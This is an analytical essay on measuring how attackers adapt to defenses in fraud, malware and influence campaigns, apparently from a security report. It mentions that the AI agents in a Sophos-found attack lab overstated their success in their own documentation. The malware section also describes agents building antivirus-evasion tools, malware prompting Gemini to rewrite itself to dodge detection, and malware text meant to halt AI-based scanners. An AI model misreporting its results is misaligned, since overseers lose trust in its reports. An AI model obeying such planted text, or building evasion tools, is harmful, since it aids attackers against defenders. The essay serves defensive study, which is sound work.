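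The figures for credit transfers, in which a customer sends money from a bank account, are more suggestive. Credit-transfer fraud grew by 24% in 2024, to €2.5 billion, and the share in which a criminal manipulated the customer into paying rose from 65% to 74%. Fraud by manipulation therefore rose from about €1.3 billion to €1.85 billion, while all other credit-transfer fraud fell slightly, from about €0.7 billion to €0.65 billion.

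That change fits the defense, because a code tied to one recipient is of little use to a thief who wants to redirect a payment but still works when the victim has been persuaded to pay the thief's account. However, the growth came years after the deadline, and tricking people would be profitable even without strong authentication. The EBA and ECB also point to social networks, where criminals find victims and gain their trust.

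Since 9 October 2025, payment companies in the euro area have had to offer Verification of Payee, which checks whether the recipient's name matches the account. Scammers might adapt by coaching victims to ignore a mismatch or by opening accounts under more convincing names. Monthly counts of such cases before and after October 2025 would be better evidence of adaptation than another annual total.

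### Fast attacks and slower workarounds

Automation is much easier to see in card testing and credential stuffing. In credential stuffing, a criminal tries usernames and passwords stolen from one website on others, because many people reuse passwords. Thousands of attempts an hour are a sign of automation, but not of adaptation. To measure adaptation, a defender has to record the time between the start of blocking and the first attempts in a new form.

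In *Introducing Adaptive Intelligence*, which announces a Cloudflare product against automated attacks, Pope gives a vendor's account of how attackers develop these new forms. Attackers send a few requests from each of many home internet addresses and change the browser details, so that every request seems to come from a new visitor. A fixed rule either blocks or allows each request, so attackers can find its limits by sending enough of them. Some of the most advanced attackers have partly automated this search.

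Such a search can take only a few lines of ordinary code, but the program that runs it is still a hidden optimizer. Suppose that a website blocks any address that makes more than 300 login attempts an hour, and an attacker knows only that the limit is below 1,000. The attacker's program tries 500 from one address and is blocked, then 250 from another and succeeds, then 375, 312 and 281. It always tries the middle of the remaining range, so it finds the limit in about ten probes. A defender who links the addresses can recognize the search from this sequence, even if each probe takes a day, because each number depends on whether the previous one worked.

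Pope says that attackers revise their methods in days, while a fixed detection model may go months without an update. A person can make such revisions in days. According to Pope, many attackers treat it as a full-time job, often in groups that trade techniques, and others buy a commercial service. So a workaround that appears at a thousand websites in one afternoon may have taken a single developer a week to write.

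Cloudflare has started to retrain its model continuously and plans to add "disposable" rules, which it would introduce and withdraw at random intervals. The rules are meant to confuse attackers, but the random timing would also make it easier to attribute a change in the attacks to a particular rule.

The dates when rules were withdrawn would help distinguish the retries that Tax and colleagues describe from a fixed rotation. An attacker checking whether an old method worked again would make occasional failed attempts while the rule was active, then many more once one succeeded. Pope similarly reports that attackers pause and come back, and may alternate between two disguises.

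Another part of the plan would make adaptation harder to observe. Cloudflare wants to recognize some automated visitors without visibly reacting, so that attackers keep making the same mistake. If the attackers then didn't change their behavior, that wouldn't be evidence that they can't adapt.

None of these methods requires AI, and the fraud totals published in 2026 don't separate frauds that used AI to choose victims or write messages from the rest. The Irish central bank recorded €180m in fraudulent payments for 2025, up more than a quarter in a year, according to the Irish Times' *Central Bank records sharp jump in fraudulent payments to €180m* (2026). In *Adyen scanned $1.6 trillion for fraud. Here's what it found*, Adams (2026) reports that the payment company Adyen, also a vendor, describes an overall decline in payment crime but says that the threat is moving to AI and to misuse by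 customers. Both trends may be real, because Adyen processes payments for businesses and probably sees little of the bank-transfer fraud that has been growing in Europe.

### Finding pricing software at German petrol stations

The clearest case of outsiders inferring an unseen algorithm from its reactions is a study of German petrol prices. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) studied whether pricing software raises competitors' prices. Trade publications reported that AI pricing software became widely available to German stations in 2017, but neither the stations nor the software companies said who was using it.

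Since August 2013, German stations have had to report their price changes to a public authority within a minute. The researchers' data covered 16,027 stations from January 2016 to December 2018. For each station, they calculated three weekly markers that software might alter: how often the station changed its price, how large the changes were, and how long it took to change its price after a rival did. The rival was the nearest station of a different brand within one kilometer.

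They then looked for a structural break, a week in which a marker moved to a new level and stayed there. For each possible week τ, they fitted the equation

yₜ = a + b·Dₜ(τ) + c·(oil price)ₜ + error

Here y is the marker, and D is 0 before week τ and 1 from then on. An F-statistic measures how much the break improves the fit. The Quandt likelihood ratio test calculates it for every eligible week and keeps the highest value. The researchers left out the first and last 15% of the period, so they tested about 109 weeks per station. With so many, some week will usually look like a break by chance, so the highest value has to exceed 8.68 to be significant at the 5% level, compared with about 3.9 for a single date chosen beforehand. Unlike CUSUM, which raises an alarm as data arrive, this test is run afterwards on the whole record.

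| Marker | Average before break | Average after break | Stations with a significant break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price changes per day | 6.2 | 9.1 | 12,919 of 13,022 |
| Minutes to respond to a rival | 63 | 54 | 5,227 of 5,646 |
| Size of price change, in cents | 2.7 | 2.9 | 11,603 of 12,974 |

Nearly every station had a significant break, so a single break was no evidence that a station had adopted pricing software. Assad and colleagues classed a station as an adopter only if its strongest breaks in at least two markers came within four weeks of each other. They classed 3,323 stations as adopters.

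Some of those matches are probably coincidences. If the break dates for two markers were unrelated and spread evenly over the 109 weeks, about 8% of stations would have both breaks within four weeks of each other. For the number and size of price changes, that would be roughly 900 stations. The researchers found 2,465, so coincidence doesn't explain most of the matches, but a fair number of stations may be in the wrong group.

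Response time also has to be corrected for how often a station changes its price, because a station that changes more often will follow its rival sooner, even if it never looks at the rival's price. If a station made six changes at random moments in a 15-hour day, its next change would come on average about 150 minutes after a rival's. With nine changes, the average would be 100 minutes. Assad and colleagues therefore controlled for the number of changes when they tested for a break in response time. A defender who measures a fraudster's response time has the same problem, because a fraudster who constantly varies their method will always seem to respond quickly.

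The evidence was that a station abruptly departed from its own habits in two ways at once. Speed alone was not enough, because a person can also change a price within 54 minutes. For most adopters, the number and size of price changes were enough evidence without response time.

### Checking the classification

The researchers never obtained a list of stations that used the software, so they could only check their results indirectly. The best check was that more than half of the adopters' breaks fell in the spring and summer of 2017, around when the software reportedly became available, even though the test had not used that date. Something else might have caused this, but it would have had to affect some stations and not others nearby.

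A station might also look like an adopter only because it was reacting to a rival that had bought the software. If this were common, neighboring stations' pricing would usually change at the same time. Of nearly 1,300 postal areas with exactly two stations, 390 had one adopter, and in 69 the second station became an adopter later. Both stations became adopters in the same month in only about 30 areas, and leaving these out did not change the main results.

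The dates were fairly precise. At 75% of stations, the second-best week for a break in the number of price changes was right next to the best. The results also held when the researchers required the breaks to come within two weeks of each other, required them to appear in diesel prices too, or excluded Shell stations, where a price-matching guarantee introduced in 2015 could have caused separate breaks.

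One piece of evidence for the availability date is disputed. A trade magazine had advertised software from the Danish company a2i Systems to German stations, but the company told the researchers that it had never been active in Germany. This doesn't refute the classification, because other vendors had German customers, but it illustrates how little even specialists knew about which stations were using which software.

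### What the software did to prices

Stations that adopted the software were, even beforehand, in more densely populated areas and had more competitors than other stations, so a direct comparison could mislead. Assad and colleagues instead predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's other stations that had adopted. A head office can help its stations install the software, and its decision shouldn't depend on conditions at any one of them. By this method, adoption raised the margin over the wholesale price by 0.8 cents per liter, or about 9%. The direct comparison showed practically no effect, so the result depends on the assumption about head offices. The estimate would be wrong if, for example, a brand changed its pricing policy in other ways when it introduced the software.

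Average margins did not change significantly after adoption at stations with no competitor in their postal area. Where there were two stations, margins stayed the same if one adopted but rose by 38% if both did. The increase began only about a year after both had adopted. By then a station had become more likely to respond to a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of its own, but no more likely to follow an increase. Undercutting a rival isn't profitable if the rival immediately matches the lower price.

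The year-long delay is better evidence of learning than the faster responses are. A fixed rule that matches every price cut would react quickly from the first day, whereas software that learns from results needs time to discover that undercutting fails. But the researchers couldn't inspect the programs, and a2i's published description of its method doesn't mention experimenting with prices.

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a short article, summarizes the final version of the study. That version replaced the size of price changes with two other markers: how strongly a station's prices respond to crude oil price shocks and to local weather. These are closer to evidence of structure, because few station managers would adjust prices for the weather week after week. About 20% of stations qualified as adopters, and margins rose by an average of 15%. In markets with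 two or three stations, the increase was almost 40% when all of them adopted. A 2020 version by Assad and the same colleagues put the increase for two-station markets at 28%. The pattern held when the markers changed, but the exact percentages are less certain than any single version suggests.

In an earlier study, published in 2016, Chen, Mislove and Wilson looked for pricing software among Amazon sellers. According to Assad and colleagues, the study measured how closely each seller's price followed a target, such as the lowest price for the same product. This can reveal pricing software even when the date of adoption is unknown. But a script that always charges one cent less than the cheapest competitor would follow its target perfectly without checking whether it was making money, so the method detects automation better than optimization.

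Both studies relied on a public record of moves by identified sellers, and the German record contained every price change by every station. Because a petrol station stays at one address, researchers could follow its prices over time and compare them with its rivals'. They could also check the wholesale price to see whether a change was a response to costs. Nobody outside the industry has a similar record for fraud. A payment company comes closer, since it can record the exact time of every attempt, including blocked ones, and can see attempts change form without waiting for chargebacks. It would still have to link attempts by the same fraudster across new cards, addresses and accounts, and this is hardest when the fraudster changes the most after a failure.

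## Malware: constant variation and real adaptation

Malware researchers have a copy of the attack itself, which fraud researchers mostly lack. They can rerun a file from 2019, record what it does and check which detectors would have caught it. But if they measure an attacker's speed by counting new files, they will greatly overstate how quickly the attacker adapts.

Security companies often identify a file by its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from its contents. Changing one byte of the file changes the hash. Polymorphic malware encrypts or rearranges its own file each time it makes a copy, so every victim may receive a file with a different hash, even though the program does the same thing when it runs. *Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026) cites a Microsoft report that the company blocked 4.5 million new malware files a day in 2025, or about 52 a second. At that rate, new files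 appear within a fraction of a second after any antivirus update, and they would have appeared without the update too.

### Counting responses instead of files

To measure adaptation, a researcher has to count changes in what the detection relied on. If an antivirus program recognizes malware by how it alters a computer's settings, a new hash doesn't help the malware's author evade detection, but a change in that behavior might. The researcher can group files by what they do when they run, then check whether the behavior changes more often shortly after a detection than at other times.

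Suppose a malware family produces 10,000 new hashes a day for 60 days. In that time, an antivirus company releases five detections of the family's behavior, and the behavior changes six times. Four of those changes come within two days after a detection.

| | In the 10 days after detections | In the other 50 days | Ratio of daily rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| New hashes | 100,000 | 500,000 | 1 |
| Changes in behavior | 4 | 2 | 10 |

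New hashes appear at the same rate whatever the company does, so they are variation rather than adaptation. The behavior changes ten times as often after a detection. If the six behavior changes had fallen on random days, the chance of four or more landing in the ten post-detection days would have been less than 1%.

Real dates aren't random, though. Malware authors and antivirus companies may both work mainly on weekdays, and companies write detections because a new version has appeared, so changes and detections tend to cluster anyway. Releasing detections on random dates would solve this, as it would for spam rules, but it would leave some customers unprotected for a few days.

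### Conficker

Conficker was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another, and from late 2008 it infected millions of Windows machines. To make it hard for defenders to cut these machines off from the worm's operators, each machine calculated a list of 250 internet domain names every day. The operators could calculate the same list and had to register only one of the names. SRI International, a research institute that analyzed the worm, reported that the calculation started from the current time. The list changed daily whether or not anyone had blocked the previous day's names, so this was also variation rather than adaptation.

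The authors' response to the blocking was different. Piscitello (2010), in *Conficker Summary and Review*, gives a chronology from inside ICANN, the organization that coordinates domain names:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 November 2008 | Version A uses 250 names a day under five endings, such as .com |
| 29 December 2008 | Version B uses 250 names a day under eight endings |
| 28 January 2009 | A small firm, already registering 500 of the names a day at its own expense, contacts ICANN for help |
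| 3 February 2009 | Security researchers, the FBI, ICANN and companies that run domain endings agree to block the names |
| 12 February 2009 | Microsoft announces the coalition and a $250,000 reward |
| 20 February 2009 | Microsoft receives reports of a new version |
| 1 April 2009 | The new version starts to choose from more than 50,000 names a day under 110 endings |

The first reports of a new version came eight days after the announcement. But Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009) dates the discovery of the version with 50,000 names to 4 March. The two dates may refer to different versions, since researchers had given the versions conflicting letters. Counting from the meeting on 3 February to 4 March, the response took 29 days. An observer who saw only network traffic would have noticed nothing until 1 April, 48 days after the announcement. Those who read the code knew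 earlier because it contained the starting date.

The timing alone is weak evidence that the malware's authors were reacting. They released version B 38 days after version A and, by Piscitello's dates, the next version 53 days after that. With a release about every 45 days, there was a better than one-in-three chance of a new version in the 17 days after the February meeting even without a reaction.

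The content of the change is much stronger evidence. Version B had kept the number of names at 250. After the coalition started to block them, Conficker's developers increased the number 200-fold and spread the names over so many endings that defenders had to coordinate more than 100 countries in less than three weeks, according to the Conficker Working Group (2010). Blocking 99% of the names would leave two or three open each day on the old list, but about 500 on the new one. The new version also let infected machines pass files directly to each other, so they depended less on the names. SRI's researchers called it "a direct retort" to the coalition.

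No language model could have helped in 2009, so one or more people, perhaps a small team, produced this response. A defender today who sees an equally well-aimed change within a few weeks can't treat it as a sign of AI.

Most infected computers also didn't take part in the response. Piscitello reports that versions A and B were still running on many machines in 2010, while the newest version had declined. Someone who tracked the average infected computer would have concluded that Conficker barely adapted.

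### Testing before release

Malware developers can test their files against antivirus software before release, whereas Conficker's developers had no way to rehearse against the coalition. Saul and colleagues cite research that found that developers often submit early versions to public scanners such as VirusTotal, which checks a file with many antivirus programs. The developers read the results and revise the file until nothing detects it. Criminal services such as AVCheck offered similar tests.

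If each revision has a 5% chance of passing every scanner, an author needs 20 attempts on average. Victims see only the last one, as with Cutwail's pretested templates. Detection therefore drops suddenly, then recovers as companies analyze the new version.

But a public scanner keeps the files, so part of the search sometimes becomes visible. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) describes HONESTCUE, a program that downloads other malware. Google's analysts found many samples that differed by small steps, all from a single VirusTotal submitter. They inferred that one person or a small group was developing it, and possibly testing it against antivirus programs. The sequence of samples is better evidence of optimization than any single sample, though a program could have made these small changes too.

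In May 2026, the security company Sophos found a testing laboratory that an attacker had left running on a rogue device inside a customer's network (Sophos, *AI Security 2026*, 2026). About a dozen AI agents, working through a commercial coding assistant, wrote attack tools and tried them on virtual machines. Some machines ran security products, and one had no protection and served as a control. The agents saved every result and used it in the next round, with human review. They produced nearly 80 modules that tested more than 70 techniques. The operator later stole data and deployed ransomware.

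Sophos estimates that the agents did in days what would probably have taken a human developer weeks, but this estimate is not based on measurements of a human team. The agents claimed in their documentation that they had almost universal success against the security products, but the evidence did not fully support this.

This hidden optimizer used AI, but Sophos found no sign of AI in the malware that the operator deployed. A victim could not have told it from the work of a skilled person, and Sophos could tell only because it had the laboratory. The laboratory also contained a component that an investigator could easily mistake for AI. According to Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion* (2026), it collected the results of completed tasks, selected follow-up actions and evaluated the new results, much as an LLM agent would. It was in fact a script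 that chose from predefined workflows.

If newly released versions of a piece of malware repeatedly get past the same two or three antivirus programs while others of similar quality catch them, the author probably tested against the programs that missed them. As with the hash-busters in spam, this pattern helps identify the defense that someone was optimizing against, but not who or what did the optimizing.

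### How quickly detectors go out of date

Researchers can also measure change by training a detector on old malware and testing it on newer files. BODMAS, a public dataset of 57,293 malicious and 77,142 harmless Windows files, records when each file first appeared. Saul and colleagues trained two detectors on files that appeared by the end of September 2019 and tested them, without retraining, on files from the following 12 months.

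One detector was a set of decision trees that used static features, which can be measured without running the file, such as its size and byte frequencies. The other used rules about behavior, which a language model wrote from the reports of a sandbox, an isolated computer that records what a program does. The model also classified the uncertain cases. The table gives the percentage of malware that each detector missed. The last row combines the first two rows, weighted by the share of malware from new families, which rose from 3% to 15%.

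| | Decision trees, Oct. 2019 | Decision trees, Sept. 2020 | Behavior rules, Oct. 2019 | Behavior rules, Sept. 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Families in the training data | 3.6 | 15.3 | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| New families | 50.3 | 27.0 | 24.1 | 16.8 |
| All malware | 5.2 | 17.1 | 6.1 | 5.4 |

The decision trees' miss rate rose by about 12 percentage points, and roughly four-fifths of that increase came from malware families in their training data. The behavior rules did not get worse. The known families had apparently changed their files' appearance much more than their behavior. Saul and colleagues note that a malware author can change many static features by accident in a routine update, but finding a new way to survive a restart, for example, takes real work. A change in behavior is therefore better evidence of a deliberate response than a change in the file.

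This drift cannot have been a reaction to these two detectors, because the researchers trained them years after the malware appeared. The malware writers may have been reacting to commercial antivirus programs that relied on similar features, or not reacting at all. This kind of benchmark measures how quickly malware changes but does not record the defenses that malware writers faced.

The behavior rules mostly failed on files with nearly empty sandbox reports. Some of those programs had crashed, and others may have detected the sandbox and stayed inactive. Hiding from a sandbox this way is clearly aimed at defenders, but an author can build it in from the start, so it need not involve feedback either.

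Saul and colleagues repeated the experiment with files from 2026 to check that the language model had not simply memorized old malware. Rules written from 4,307 of the 2026 files caught 93.9% of another 589, close to the 94.2% that the rules alone had caught in BODMAS. The check does not measure how quickly rules written in 2026 go out of date.

Bošanský, Hospodková and colleagues (2024), in *Counteracting Concept Drift by Learning with Future Malware Predictions*, measured how malware detectors' performance changed from week to week, using 3.7 million files that the antivirus company Avast received in the second half of 2019. Detectors trained in July and early August caught only 60% to 75% of the malware in some October weeks, while those trained in September caught more than 95%. The older detectors then improved, catching over 80% in a week at the end of November, presumably because some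 malware resembling the summer's had become common again. A detector's age is therefore a poor measure of how much attackers have changed their malware.

The same researchers suggest three reasons drift might be partly predictable. A family that is spreading quickly will probably still be spreading next week (inertia), malware authors copy each other's successful methods, and they make small, easy changes to avoid detection. One of the two prediction methods the researchers compared, adversarial training, alters the features of known malware in whatever direction most confuses the current detector, then trains the detector on the result. If malware authors were mainly searching for weaknesses in a detector like this one, the altered samples should have resembled the next period's malware. But training on them changed the detection rate very little, with results ranging from about 3 percentage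 points worse to 1.2 points better.

The other method used neural networks that learned how malware families had changed in the past and applied the same changes to current samples. Bošanský and colleagues tested it on the 21 families that changed most, and it raised the detection rate by up to 10% in some cases. Past changes were a better guide to future malware than the detector's weaknesses. This fits inertia and copying better than a fresh search against each new detector, but it is only weak evidence against such a search, because the real malware writers faced other detectors and the altered samples might not correspond to any working program.

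Some malware contains text meant to make an AI-based scanner stop its analysis. Cisco Talos, a security research group, traced one such technique to an instructor who teaches simulated attacks, and found it in unrelated malware within 12 months of its first confirmed criminal use (Markovic, 2026, *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move*). Those who copied it may never have had a file caught by an AI scanner. As with AI-written spam, the delay measures how quickly attackers adopted the technique, not how quickly they responded to a failure.

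### Malware that calls a language model

Since 2025, researchers have found malware that contacts a language model while it runs. The best-known example is PROMPTFLUX, described in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025). One version prompts Google's Gemini model to rewrite the malware's entire source code every hour to avoid antivirus detection. In another, the malware's author had disabled the function that would install the new code, though the program still saved Gemini's responses. Google judged that the malware was still being tested and could not yet compromise a victim's device.

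Malware that is rewritten on a timer is not adapting, even when a language model does the rewriting to evade detection. The hourly version would request a new copy whether every antivirus program had missed the last one or several had caught it elsewhere. It therefore fails the test that Kenton and colleagues use for an agent, which is whether a system would act differently if its actions had different consequences. A program that used feedback would keep a version that worked.

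Hourly rewriting helps malware survive only if antivirus companies learn to recognize each version within hours. Suppose instead that antivirus programs catch 10% of new versions immediately and never catch the rest. A copy that keeps its first version then has a 90% chance of lasting a day, but one that rewrites itself into 24 new versions has only a 0.9²⁴, or 8%, chance.

Such a program could still appear to learn. PROMPTFLUX tries to copy itself to other drives, and each rewrite starts from the current code. If versions that antivirus programs miss make more copies of themselves, and their rewrites keep whatever helped them avoid detection, selection could improve the malware even if no copy uses feedback. PROMPTFLUX also requested the latest release of its Gemini model, so its rewrites might have improved simply because Google updated the model.

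PROMPTSTEAL, which a Russian state hacking group used against Ukraine, was the first malware that Google saw calling a language model in a live operation. It requests commands from the model for collecting information and documents, then runs them "blindly", according to Google. The prompts that Google published contain nothing about the victim's computer, although Sophos writes that the model generates commands for each environment. The malware sends the same request each time, though the wording of the commands it receives may vary.

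PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program, comes closer to real adaptation. According to the May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), it sends Gemini a goal and a description of the phone's current screen, and Gemini returns a tap or swipe for the malware to perform. If the malware repeats this after each action, the next description will include the effect of the last tap, so the malware can try something else when a button didn't respond. That would give it feedback about the phone's layout but would not make it any better at avoiding antivirus programs.

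In September 2026 Talos described CLOSEDQUORUM, Windows malware that needs no continuing commands from an operator. It has four commercial models vote on whether it should steal data, inject code or make itself permanent on the machine. An outside observer would have trouble recognizing the models' role from the malware's behavior. Three actions carried out once each can occur in only six orders, so a script that picked an order at random would match the models' order one time in six.

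Direct traces are more useful here than speed or structure. Talos searches information about a file for prompts and the addresses of AI providers, and Sophos considers traffic to such providers one of the few reliable signs of malware like PROMPTSTEAL. A prompt in the file doesn't prove that the malware uses it (PROMPTFLUX, for example, contains a switched-off function), so Talos has a separate category for files with combinations of traces that suggest the AI component works.

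Such malware was rare in attacks as of an August report by Unit 42 (2026), the research team of Palo Alto Networks. Of 405 samples with some connection to AI, only 12 had appeared on computers protected by the company's endpoint software. Most of the samples were proofs of concept, security tests or researchers' submissions. Such a count would not include malware from the AI-run laboratory that Sophos found, because the finished malware contained no AI.

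## Influence campaigns: reactions to takedowns and the arrival of AI text

A covert influence campaign spreads political messages through fake people, news outlets or institutes and hides who runs it. Its operators find out quickly when a platform removes an account or blocks an ad, and they can count views, clicks and replies. Learning whether the messages changed anyone's mind is much harder.

Some operators try to measure their results anyway. DomainTools, a company that investigates internet domains, believes that the Russian firm Structura tracks how each narrative performs in the long-running Doppelganger campaign. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a Russian operation that promoted favorable articles about the presidential representative Kirill Dmitriev in the United States while surveying Americans on whether they viewed him positively. The surveys are ambiguous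 evidence that the operation was seeking feedback, though, because it often asked leading questions to produce statistics for its ads.

Feedback may also be meant for a manager. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that one operator repeatedly asked ChatGPT for Russian-language summaries of several Telegram channels' activity. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) reports that Russian operatives in another campaign used the chatbot to update their bosses. If those bosses judge operators by how many posts they produce, an operator does well by posting a lot, whether or not anyone reads the posts. An observer who assumes the goal is persuasion could then miss the optimization.

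Platforms can see logins, payments and blocked attempts, and an AI company can see what its users ask for, but outsiders mostly see what is still public. DFRLab, a disinformation research group, identified 568 of the campaign's ads in *Doppelganger targets Ukrainian and French audiences via Facebook ads* (2024). The ads typically disappeared within a day, and the ones DFRLab had seen targeting Ukraine were then missing from Meta's public ad library. Someone who searched the library later might have concluded that the campaign had not targeted Ukraine.

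View counts can mislead outsiders too. Suppose an operator posts 50 copies of message A and 50 of message B every day. If the platform's recommendation system detects that people respond more to B and shows it to nine times as many of them, B gets 90% of the views. Someone who samples what users see may conclude that the operator learned which message works, even though the operator's posting never changed. Counting posts instead of views avoids this mistake.

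### Social bots and coordinated accounts

Social bots are software-run accounts that interact with people at scale. *A Decade of Social Bot Detection* (Cresci, 2020) reviews how they and their detectors changed. Early bots had bare profiles and repeated themselves, so a classifier could judge each account separately. Later bots had realistic profiles and mixed ordinary chatter with their advertising or propaganda. They looked like people when examined one at a time, so researchers began to examine groups. In a method called social fingerprinting, Cresci and colleagues wrote each account's history as a string of letters, with different letters for a post, a reply and a repost, and searched for long sequences that many accounts shared.

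Better bots in each generation don't prove that any bot maker learned from failure, because population selection or an ordinary search program could also produce them. In *Better Safe Than Sorry*, Cresci, Petrocchi and colleagues (2019) produced a new generation artificially with a genetic algorithm, a program that repeatedly recombines and alters candidates and keeps the best. They started from the behavior of known bots and created versions that escaped existing detectors.

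Group detection usually depends on a principle that Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) state in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*: if accounts' activity is suspiciously similar, they are unlikely to be independent. The similarity may be in their timing, links or text. Suppose that each of 10,000 accounts shares 20 links a month, chosen at random from the 1,000 most popular. The probability that a given pair has five or more links in common is about 1 in 41,000. But 10,000 accounts form about 50 million pairs, so roughly 1,200 pairs would match that closely by chance. Requiring at least eight shared links reduces the expected number of accidental matches to 0.03.

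Real supporters of one party tend to share the same links because they read the same websites and react to the same news, so the investigator needs to compare suspects with genuine accounts that have similar interests. Schroeder and colleagues also point out that genuine grassroots campaigns often come in bursts.

In *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), OpenAI connected two sets of accounts on X partly because members of both had quoted the same post, by an unrelated user, within a few hours. With a popular post, that could easily be a coincidence. But OpenAI checked every account that had quoted it, and all of them appeared to be fake, with few or no followers and creation dates in late 2025.

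This is good evidence that the accounts had a common director, but it isn't evidence of optimization. A scheduling script can make 500 accounts post the same link at noon every day regardless of how people respond. Conversely, a person with one account who tries several headlines and keeps the popular ones is optimizing without coordinating with anyone.

An observer can use coordination to identify which accounts to study as a unit, like the infected computers in the Storm botnet. If a platform removes some of these accounts for one kind of post, the observer can check whether the others stop making such posts.

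### Doppelganger's replacements and changes of tactics

Doppelganger became known for websites that imitate real news outlets. Meta first reported on it in 2022 and calls it the most persistent covert Russian influence operation that it tracks. According to Packet Storm's *Russian ‘Doppelganger’ influence campaign exposed through internal documents, seized accounts*, the US Department of Justice attributes it to three organizations: Structura, the Social Design Agency and ANO Dialog. Its history includes several dated defenses and returns:

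| Date | Defense or event | What Doppelganger did |
|---|---|---|
| From 2022 | Meta blocks the imitation news domains | Switches to redirect links with long or unrelated addresses |
| April 2024 | Meta keeps blocking its users and infrastructure | Stops posting either kind of link on Meta's platforms |
| 4 September 2024 | US authorities seize 32 domains | Has 12 new sites about a month later |
| Late January 2026 | No defense reported | Stops its daily activity on Meta's platforms for over a month |
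| March 2026 | Hungarian election approaches | Returns with the same tactics and targets Hungary |
| Late May 2026 | Election is over | Targets France and Germany again, but not Israel |

Doppelganger replaced lost accounts very quickly. In early 2024, Meta described it as a "smash-and-grab" effort that lost accounts and other assets every day but kept spending on new ones. Its websites lasted longer. CircleID's *A DNS Investigation of the 32 Doppelganger Websites* found that 24 of the seized domains dated from 2022 or 2023, at least eight months before the seizure. DFRLab's *Doppelganger websites persist one month following US government seizures* (2024) describes 12 new sites that had the same features and narratives as earlier ones and were connected to the seized domains.

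This kind of replacement is restocking. The operators presumably noticed that they had lost domains and wanted replacements, but the new sites were no harder to recognize than the old ones. A program that keeps 100 accounts running by replacing any that disappear would do the same, without any information about why they were gone.

A fast return is also weak evidence of a fast reaction, because the operator may have prepared the replacements before the takedown. Meta found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts mass-produced in Pakistan, and believes the makers were probably storing them so they would look established when used. Anyone who buys such accounts can return within minutes with ones that are months old. Creation dates are therefore more useful than return dates. If someone registered the 12 new sites before 4 September, the seizure can't have influenced their design, though it may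 have influenced when the operators started using them.

The changes in links are much better evidence of adaptation. CyberScoop, citing Meta, reports that the group switched to redirects after Meta flagged and blocked the imitation domains, and later stopped posting links altogether. Each change removed the feature that Meta had been blocking, but the redirects looked more obviously fake and got fewer clicks, and an ad without a link can't bring anyone to a website. An operator interested only in website traffic would have had little reason to continue on Meta's platforms after that. This suggests that the operators also valued getting their messages onto the platform, or perhaps just reporting a large number of ads.

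The operation took about two years to make these two changes, while it was replacing accounts daily. Its response latency would be a day or less if measured by the arrival of new accounts, but many months if measured by changes in the form of the posts. People could easily adapt within the longer delay, so it is not evidence for or against software.

The events of 2026 are harder to connect to a defense. Meta doesn't say why the activity stopped in January. If the operators had spent the pause working out how to evade detection, they would probably have come back with different tactics, but Meta saw the same high-volume ads with short text and no links. The Hungarian election easily explains the new target, much as Christmas explains changes in spam.

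Meanwhile, the organizations behind Doppelganger started several smaller campaigns with more varied methods. Meta attributes this to years of defensive pressure. That is plausible, but ANO Dialog's larger role in campaigns abroad could also have brought in different people and habits. At least one offshoot went back to complex redirects, which Meta had reported in 2023 and 2024. The operators could be retrying an old method, as Tax and colleagues describe in fraud, or a new team could be following old instructions.

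A smaller network, which Meta traced to France and Spain, adapted more closely to a particular rule. To avoid Meta's restrictions on political advertising, it ran patriotic but nonpolitical ads to attract followers, then posted political content to those followers without paying for ads. Meta found links to freelancers who were likely working for Russian individuals, which suggests that people designed this workaround. Its timing is unclear, so they may have planned it from the start after reading the advertising policy.

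AI companies also ban users. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes a Russian campaign that the company had exposed in October 2024 and banned again a year later. By then, the operators were also making videos with other companies' AI tools. If a banned operator switches to a competitor, the first company's records may show the activity ending even though it continues elsewhere.

### A propaganda site that started using AI

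*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied a campaign before and after it adopted a new tool. The campaign's website, DC Weekly, posed as an American news outlet but belonged to a Russian influence operation. It published invented stories, such as a claim that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts, among thousands of articles taken from elsewhere. The researchers collected nearly everything on the site before the BBC exposed it in December 2023, and analyzed 22,889 articles from April to November that year.

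Researchers used the text of DC Weekly's articles to date its adoption of AI. Before 20 September 2023, they could trace every article to another website, from which DC Weekly had copied it almost word for word. From that day on, the wording was new, but many articles still had the same facts, quotations and images as a story published elsewhere on the same day. One article from 20 September also contained a note that it "has been generated using OpenAI's GPT-3 language model".

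After the switch to AI, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its more active period before. Wack and colleagues excluded the two months just before the switch, when output had dropped, to avoid exaggerating the increase. The drop also made volume a worse guide than the text to the date of the switch. A search for a structural break in weekly output, like the one Assad and colleagues used on petrol prices, might have picked the week when the drop began. Hiring more people could also have raised output, and the researchers can't rule out that or other changes inside the operation.

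The range of topics grew as well. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate each article's mixture of 28 topics, then calculated the mixture's entropy, which is higher when an article is spread over more topics. Average entropy rose about 55%, from 0.29 to 0.45. A separate language model scored how strongly articles concerned particular subjects. Between June and October, the average score for guns rose from 0.29 to 0.69 and the score for crime from 0.61 to 0.83. The Hamas attack on Israel on 7 October accounts for some of the new subject matter, but guns and crime still increased after the researchers controlled for mentions of Israel and Ukraine.

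These changes may be side effects of the tool. Before using AI, the site mostly copied from the right-wing website The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state outlet RT, whose stories already had the slant it wanted. With AI, it could take a Fox News story or a Russian-language report and have the model add the slant, so it could draw on more sources. Wack and colleagues accept that the shift in topics could have been accidental.

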